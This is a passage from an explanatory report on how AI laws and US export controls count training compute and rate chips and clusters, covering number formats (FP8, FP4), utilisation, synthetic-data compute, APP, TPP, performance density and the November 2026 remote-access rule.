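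Either percentage gives the right total if it is multiplied by the peak it was calculated from. If DeepSeek had multiplied its FP8 peak by a 35% utilisation calculated from the 16-bit peak, it would have counted twice as many operations as the chips performed. This mistake is easy to make because published utilisation figures don't always come with the peak they refer to.

When a run mixes formats, its peak speed depends on the share of operations in each. NVIDIA's 4-bit training run, described earlier, kept 16% of the linear layers in BF16. Suppose that 84% of a run's operations were in FP4 and 16% in BF16, on Rubin chips with dense peaks of 35 and 4 petaflop/s. At full speed, a chip would need 2.4 seconds for the FP4 part of every 10^17 operations (84 ÷ 35) and 4 seconds for the BF16 part (16 ÷ 4). The total of 6.4 seconds gives an average of 15.6 petaflop/s, less than half of the FP4 peak.

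Averaging the two peaks by their share of operations would give 30 petaflop/s, nearly twice the correct figure. The Commission's guidelines explain how to average over different chips but not over different formats on one chip. For a run that mixes formats, a developer would do better to count the operations from the model.

### Work outside the main run

Both counting methods require a list of the work to include, and the EU's list is longer than the American ones. California and New York include the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to the model. The Commission asks developers to include, as a general rule, all computation that contributes to the model's capabilities. That includes the computation used to generate text for training, unless the text is publicly accessible.

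The total includes compute used to generate synthetic text that is later discarded. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, and the compute for generating all 100 counts. Generating a token takes a forward pass, about 2 FLOP per parameter, while training on it takes about 6. If the samples are equally long and the same model is used for generation and training, generating the 100 samples takes 200 units of compute and training on the 10 takes 60. A developer who relies on heavily filtered synthetic data can therefore have a total several times the 6 × P × D figure.

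Developers needn't count compute used for safety tests, failed experiments, training separate reward models (which score a model's answers during reinforcement learning), or training a larger "parent" model whose outputs a smaller model learns to imitate. The last exclusion can keep a capable model below the threshold. A company could use 10^26 FLOP to train a parent model and then train a smaller model from it with under 10^25. The presumption wouldn't apply to the smaller model, though the Commission could still designate it.

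What is included can change a total by more than the choice between FP8 and 16-bit peaks does. Counting operations from the chips used is also least reliable for text generation, because a chip that produces one token at a time often waits for data from memory and may use only a small share of its peak.

### What FP8 and FP4 cost in quality

Counting all formats equally makes sense if an 8-bit operation contributes about as much to a model as a 16-bit one. There is good evidence that this holds for FP8. Micikevicius and colleagues found almost no loss of quality at 175 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained two smaller models in both FP8 and BF16, each for about a trillion tokens, and found that the training loss (the prediction error that training tries to reduce) differed by less than 0.25%.

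FP4 training gives slightly worse results than FP8. NVIDIA's NVFP4 model, trained mostly, not entirely, in FP4, almost matched its FP8 counterpart on MMLU-Pro but was slightly behind on coding. Its loss was less than 1% above the FP8 model's for most of the run, and the gap grew to a little over 1.5% near the end.

NVIDIA also compared two 4-bit formats on an 8-billion-parameter model. The model needed 36% more training tokens to reach the same loss with MXFP4, in which 32 numbers share a scale factor, than with NVFP4, in which 16 do. Under the 6 × P × D formula, 36% more tokens means 36% more operations. A developer who chooses a poorer format and compensates with more training data therefore has a higher operation count under the law for a model of the same quality.

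*Scaling Laws for Precision* (Kumar, Ankner and colleagues, 2024) concludes from 465 training runs that a model trained in low precision behaves like one with fewer parameters. That would support giving low-precision operations less weight in the count. But the researchers tested their predictions only on models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, and NVIDIA's results suggest that the right weight depends a lot on the details of the format.

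### Should a 4-bit operation count for less?

US export controls already weight a chip's operations by their bit length. If lawmakers did the same for training compute and counted a 16-bit operation as one, an FP8 operation would count as half and an FP4 operation as a quarter. The model in the worked example would total 3.1 × 10^25 if trained in 16-bit arithmetic, 1.5 × 10^25 in FP8 and 0.8 × 10^25 in FP4. The FP4 total is below the EU threshold, so the developer could avoid the presumption by switching to FP4, even if the model turned out almost as capable.

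This objection is serious if the threshold is meant to identify capable models. A recital of the AI Act describes training compute as one of the relevant approximations for capability, and bit length is a poor guide to capability. Training in FP8 uses half as many bits per number as BF16 and produces nearly the same model, while MXFP4 and NVFP4 both use 4-bit numbers but differ by 36% in the training data they need.

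The case for weighting is stronger if the threshold is meant to identify developers with large resources. Narrow formats make operations cheaper, so a fixed number of them takes less hardware every year and the law covers smaller developers. The next table shows how long 10,000 chips would take to reach each threshold at 40% of their dense peak, which is optimistic for FP8 and FP4.

| Chip and format | Days to 10^25 FLOP | Days to 10^26 FLOP |
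|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 29 | 292 |
| Rubin, 16-bit | 7.2 | 72 |
| Rubin, FP8 | 1.7 | 17 |
| Rubin, FP4 | 0.8 | 8 |

On the same assumption, a single 72-GPU Rubin rack training in FP8 would cross the EU threshold in about 230 days. At the 17% of FP8 peak that DeepSeek achieved, it would take about a year and a half.

Going from the H100 in 16-bit to Rubin in FP8 cuts the time by a factor of almost 18. The faster chip accounts for a factor of 4 and the narrower format for 4.4. Weighting operations by precision would correct only for the narrower format, so lawmakers would still have to raise the threshold as chips improved. A higher threshold would account for both causes and keep the counting rule simple.

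New York's original cost test would have adjusted for the number format indirectly. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 FLOP in 16-bit arithmetic takes about 70 million H100-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, that costs $140 million, above the law's $100 million minimum. The H100 has a higher peak speed in FP8, so at the same utilisation the run would cost $70 million and the law wouldn't have applied. A weakness of a cost test is that its result depends on market prices and on the developer's own assessment of them.

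In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that compute should serve as an initial filter for deciding which models deserve closer scrutiny. Some miscounting is acceptable in a filter if regulators examine the models it catches and can add ones it misses. On that view, counting operations equally at every precision is good enough, and it matters more whether 10^25 operations is still the right threshold.

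Article 51 of the AI Act requires the Commission to amend the compute threshold when necessary to reflect technical developments such as better algorithms or "increased hardware efficiency", which seems to include faster arithmetic in narrow formats. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026) reported that an internal note listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that by April, experts and EU governments had urged an update but the Commission had not committed to one. It also said that tens of models were expected to pass 10^25 operations in the following months.

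California's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the state's definition of a frontier model. The law directs it to favour definitions that developers can apply early and easily and that outsiders can check. Weighting operations by precision would make the definition harder to apply and check. Anyone who knows a dense model's size and the amount of training data can estimate an unweighted total, but a weighted one would also require knowing the number format of every layer.

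## How do export controls and cluster thresholds rate chips and machines?

Export controls rate hardware by its peak speed. An exporter has to classify a chip before anyone has trained a model on it, so a limit on total operations, like those in the AI laws, wouldn't work. US rules use three measures of speed. Adjusted Peak Performance, adopted in 2006, counts only 64-bit arithmetic. The 2022 definition of a "supercomputer" has one limit in FP64 and another in FP32. Total Processing Performance (TPP), which governs AI chips, accepts any number format and multiplies the operation rate by the width of the numbers in bits. How two machines compare can depend heavily on the measure used. A cluster of 10,000 NVIDIA B300s has less than 1% of El Capitan's FP64 peak but 86% of its TPP.

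### Adjusted Peak Performance

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes export rules. Before 2006, its formula for computer performance counted operations on short numbers as well as 64-bit ones. By then, cheap PC processors had multimedia instructions that do many short operations at once. The bureau's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) says that counting the short operations overstated these processors' scientific capability by as much as a factor of two.

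US officials wanted to control vector supercomputers, which apply one instruction to a long row of numbers and which they considered especially valuable for national security. They did not want to catch clusters of ordinary processors as well, and they concluded that FP64 speed was the best way to tell the two apart. The states of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on arms and dual-use goods, agreed to the new formula in December 2005:

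APP = W₁R₁ + W₂R₂ + … + WₙRₙ

R is a processor's peak FP64 rate in teraflop/s, and W is a weight of 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for all others. The weights roughly reflect how well the two kinds of processor performed on real programs. The result is in weighted teraflops (WT). The original limit of 0.75 WT allowed ordinary processors a combined peak of 2.5 teraflop/s, but vector processors only 0.83. BIS chose that level partly because Chinese clusters of ordinary processors were already on the TOP500, so controlling machines of that speed would have achieved little.

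Processors count together if they share memory or if specially designed hardware connects them, but not if an ordinary local network does. BIS had considered simply counting processors, or including the speed of memory and the links between processors. It rejected these options because they were hard to define or required more confidential data from manufacturers.

The formula gives a rate of zero to any processor that can't handle 64-bit numbers, however fast it is in other formats. That suited the scientific machines of 2006 but badly underrates AI chips. The control list of the Hong Kong Trade and Industry Department uses a limit of 70 WT. Eight H100s, the usual number in a server, have a combined FP64 peak of 536 teraflop/s, or 161 WT with the lower weight and 482 WT with the higher one. Eight B300s are much faster for AI, but their combined FP64 peak is 10.4 teraflop/s, or between 3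 and 9 WT, which is far below the limit.

APP is still in use alongside TPP. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 748*, a copy of the regulations as of August 2026, requires export applications for computers to include the computers' APP. Applications for AI chips or equipment containing them must include the total TPP.

### The space of 400 racks

In October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security restricted exports of items for use in supercomputers in China. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the bureau justified the restrictions by citing China's strategy of "military-civil fusion", which uses civilian technology to modernise its armed forces.

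The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 772*, in the version current as of August 2026, defines a supercomputer as any system with a theoretical peak of at least 100 petaflop/s in FP64, or 200 in FP32, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic metres). That is the volume of 400 racks measuring 4 × 4 × 6.5 feet, although the space may include empty floor between racks. Because the definition uses peak speeds, it applies whether or not the machine ever runs HPL.

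The volume condition presumably exists to exclude chips scattered thinly across a large site. The builder of a GPU machine would find it hard to avoid the limit by spreading out the chips. About 1,490 H100s reach the FP64 limit, and spreading them over 400 racks would put fewer than four in each, whereas one ordinary server holds eight.

The FP32 limit has become more useful than the FP64 limit as chip makers have cut FP64 performance. The table shows how many chips it takes to reach each limit, assuming an FP32 peak of about 80 teraflop/s for the B300.

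| Chip | Chips for 100 petaflop/s in FP64 | Chips for 200 petaflop/s in FP32 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,490 | 2,990 |
| Rubin | 3,030 | 1,540 |
| B300 | 76,900 | about 2,500 |

With an FP64 limit alone, a company could put tens of thousands of B300s in one hall without building a "supercomputer", but 35 racks of 72 B300s are enough to reach the FP32 limit.

Newer ways of computing, such as emulated FP64 and TF32, have made both limits ambiguous because the definition mentions neither. If Rubin's 200 teraflop/s of emulated FP64 counted as double precision, 500 GPUs would reach the double-precision limit instead of 3,030. If its dense TF32 peak of 2 petaflop/s counted as single precision, 100 GPUs would reach the single-precision limit. However, the definition specifies "32-bit", which suggests that the 19-bit TF32 doesn't count.

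### How TPP works

The 2022 rule also controlled individual chips if their operation rate multiplied by bit length was at least 4,800 and they could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. NVIDIA responded with the H800, which kept the H100's 16-bit and FP8 speeds but had slower links to other chips. A year later, BIS removed the loophole. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the old criteria with two simpler categories based on TPP and a new measure, performance density.

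The text in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) gives the formula:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the peak number of multiply-adds per second, in trillions. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, so 2 × MacTOPS normally equals the teraflop/s figure on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the wider input to the multiplication. An FP8 multiplication therefore counts as 8-bit even when the chip adds the products in FP32.

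For the H100, the formula gives:

FP64: 67 × 64 = 4,288
FP16: 989 × 16 = 15,824
FP8: 1,979 × 8 = 15,832

Going from FP16 to FP8 halves the bit length and doubles the operation rate, so their product barely changes. In a similar example from BIS, a chip can reach the 4,800 threshold with 300 teraflop/s at 16 bits or 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. The same threshold equates to 75 teraflop/s in FP64 and 1,200 in FP4.

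TPP stays the same across precisions only if speed doubles each time the width halves. On the H100, FP16 is a quarter as wide as FP64 but about fifteen times as fast, so its TPP is 3.7 times as high. Newer chips deviate much more from this pattern.

| Chip | TPP from FP64 | TPP from dense FP8 | TPP from dense FP4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 4,288 | 15,832 | – |
| B200 | 2,560 | 36,000 | 36,000 |
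| B300 | 83 | 40,000 | 60,000 |
| Rubin | 2,112 | 140,000 | 140,000 |

The rule uses a chip's highest TPP in any number format, so cutting FP64 performance does not lower the rating of a chip that scores higher in another format. It also requires the dense rate, which excludes the operations vendors count when a chip skips zeros. The B300's official TPP is therefore 60,000, more than 700 times what its FP64 units would give.

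Using the highest value can also exaggerate a chip's advantage for a particular user. The B300's TPP is two-thirds higher than the B200's because it runs FP4 at three times the speed of FP8, compared with twice on the B200. A developer who trains in FP8 would gain only about 11%. Rubin's TPP of 140,000 similarly overstates its performance for anyone who trains in 16-bit formats, for which the figure would be 64,000.

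Although TPP is associated with AI, chips designed for science can also exceed the main AI-chip threshold of 4,800. AMD lists about 123 teraflop/s for the FP64 matrix units of El Capitan's chip, and multiplying by 64 bits gives 7,872 from FP64 alone. The processor in LineShine, the machine at the top of the TOP500, would fall below the threshold in both FP64 and FP16. Its FP64 peak is 60.3 teraflop/s and its FP16 peak is four times that, so both formats give about 3,860.

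### Why chip area matters

Designers could get around a limit on TPP alone by splitting one large chip into several small ones. A limit on performance density prevents this, because performance density is TPP divided by the area of silicon, in square millimetres, that uses modern non-planar transistors.

The H100 has a TPP of 15,832 and an area of 814 square millimetres, so its performance density is 15,832 ÷ 814, or 19.4. If a designer cut it into four equal chips, each would have a TPP of 3,958, which is below 4,800, but the density would still be 19.4. All four would be controlled, because the rule covers any chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92. The designer would have to cut the H100 into ten pieces before each fell below 1,600, and connecting ten times as many chips would add expense and reduce speed.

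The full set of thresholds has two categories, which the regulations call 3A090.a and 3A090.b:

| TPP | Performance density | Category |
|---|---|---|
| 4,800 or more | Any | a |
| 1,600 to under 4,800 | 5.92 or more | a |
| 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 | b |
| 1,600 to under 2,400 | 3.2 to under 5.92 | b |
| Under 1,600 | Any | Neither |

BIS exempts chips with a TPP below 4,800 if their makers neither design nor market them for data centres, which spares many gaming GPUs.

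Designers can still aim for specifications just below the thresholds. NVIDIA's H20, made for China, has a dense 16-bit peak of 148 teraflop/s, which gives a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9. Both figures are just low enough to avoid category b. But the speed of running a trained language model depends heavily on memory speed, which neither TPP nor density measures, and the H20's memory is faster than the H100's. The US government imposed a separate licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025.

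### Sales to China in 2026

Memory speed became part of the published criteria in January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) ended the presumption that the government would refuse licences to export certain chips from the United States to China and Macau. It now considers applications case by case if a chip has both:

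- a TPP below 21,000
- total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second.

BIS names NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has the same 16-bit peak as the H100, so its TPP is about 15,800, and its memory bandwidth is 4,800 gigabytes per second. The MI325X has a dense 16-bit peak of 1,307 teraflop/s, for a TPP of about 20,900, which suggests that BIS chose the TPP limit to include it. The B200 exceeds both limits, with a TPP of 36,000 and memory bandwidth of 8,000 gigabytes per second.

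Meeting the limits doesn't guarantee a licence. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. The exporter must show that the sales won't delay US orders, and the buyer must screen remote users. An independent laboratory in the United States must check the chips' specifications, including TPP, which is a theoretical peak and so can't be verified by timing a program alone.

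### The cluster test of 10^20 operations per second

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, since revoked, required companies to report any cluster in a single data centre with network links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak capacity of 10^20 integer or floating-point operations per second (100 exaflop/s) for training AI. The order did not specify a number format.

At full speed, a cluster that just met the test would complete 10^26 operations, the order's reporting threshold for training runs, in a million seconds, or 11.6 days. At 40% utilisation it would take 29 days, so the order covered clusters that could finish a reportable run within about a month.

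The number of chips needed to reach the threshold depends heavily on which peak is used. The last column uses El Capitan's peaks, with the TOP500's Rpeak for FP64.

| Peak used | H100s needed | El Capitan's share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| FP64 | 1,490,000 | 2.8% |
| FP16, dense | 101,000 | 44% |
| FP8, dense | 50,500 | 87% |
| FP8, sparse | 25,300 | 175% |

El Capitan could therefore be far below the threshold or well above it. The words "for training AI" rule out the FP64 reading and make the sparse one doubtful. In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule to carry out the order. The proposed rule specified a peak "without sparsity", which would have put El Capitan below the threshold. President Trump revoked the order before BIS finalized the rule.

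Under the proposal, a cluster's peak was still twice as high in FP8 as in 16-bit. Whether the original Colossus cluster, with 100,000 H100s, was reportable depended only on the format used. Its dense peak was 99 exaflop/s in 16-bit, just under the threshold, and 198 exaflop/s in FP8, almost twice the threshold.

If the test had survived, faster chips would also have changed which clusters it covered. About 5,700 Rubin GPUs have a combined dense FP8 peak of 10^20 operations per second, and half as many, or 40 racks, reach it in dense FP4. In 2023, reaching the same threshold took tens of thousands of chips.

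### A cluster limit in TPP

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 again limits computing power at the level of the data centre, this time measured in TPP. It closes a gap in the chip controls, which restricted shipments to China but still let Chinese companies rent the same chips in other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule's purpose as preventing companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing restrictions.

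According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre providing more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing to companies based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A company counts as based there if its headquarters or ultimate parent is there. Data centres count together if their operator links them to share work as a unified whole. Operators already providing this much computing have 90 days to obtain a licence.

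Converting the limit into chips and exaflops takes only division:

| | TPP per chip | Chips needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| B300 | 60,000 | 201 |
| Rubin | 140,000 | 86 |

The limit equals 0.75 exaflop/s of dense 16-bit peak, 1.5 of dense FP8 or 3 of dense FP4. In FP8, that is about 1/67 of the old 10^20 threshold. The two differ because the executive order asked the owners of the largest clusters for information, while the new rule restricts what particular customers can use.

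The Bureau of Industry and Security had already applied TPP to more than single chips. Its AI Diffusion Rule, issued in January 2025, aimed to regulate the worldwide spread of "large clusters" of advanced chips and included TPP allocations for individual countries. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and the November 2026 rule formally rescinded most of it. The new rule also requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exclusion for qualifying buyers with US headquarters. Morrison Foerster's summary of the changes lists no change to the TPP and density thresholds for chips.

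### Machines that trade places

The next table compares two scientific supercomputers with a hypothetical AI cluster of 10,000 B300s. LineShine's low-precision figures use its FP16 peak, El Capitan's use dense FP8 and the B300 cluster's use dense FP4.

| Machine | FP64 peak, as a multiple of the 100-petaflop limit | Fastest dense peak, as a share of 10^20 | Total TPP, millions |
|---|---|---|---|
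| El Capitan | 28 | 87% | 699 |
| LineShine | 27 | 11% | 175 |
| 10,000 B300s | 0.13 | 150% | 600 |

The B300 cluster rates very low in FP64, but its fastest dense peak makes it the only one of the three above the old reporting threshold. An FP64 measure can still identify machines for weapons simulation, its original purpose, but it can't identify AI clusters built from chips like the B300. Lowering the FP64 limit enough to include them would also include a great many ordinary scientific systems.

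TPP has the opposite problem. It rates El Capitan slightly above the B300 cluster, although a laboratory may use El Capitan for physics simulations that don't use its FP8 units. A formula based on a chip's fastest format can't distinguish simulation from AI work, because the same chips can do both.

US regulators have dealt with this mostly by adding conditions on use instead of refining how they measure speed. The supercomputer rule applies to machines in China, the executive order specified capacity for training AI, and the November 2026 rule depends on who uses the data centre. These conditions reduce the number of machines covered by a broad measure of speed, but enforcing them requires knowing what happens after the sale. The November rule also covers later changes of use, so an operator that starts serving a Chinese company could need a licence for chips it already owns.

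BIS is accepting comments on the rule until 19 January 2027, and Morrison Foerster identifies the 12,000,000 threshold and how the rule counts data centres together as key issues for companies to raise. The threshold is already low for operators using the newest chips. One 72-GPU Rubin rack has a TPP of about 10.1 million, so a Chinese customer could rent one rack without triggering the licence requirement, but not two. Two racks would come to only 9.2 million if rated on 16-bit arithmetic, but a customer using only that format would still trigger the requirement because the rating depends on the fastest format the chip offers.
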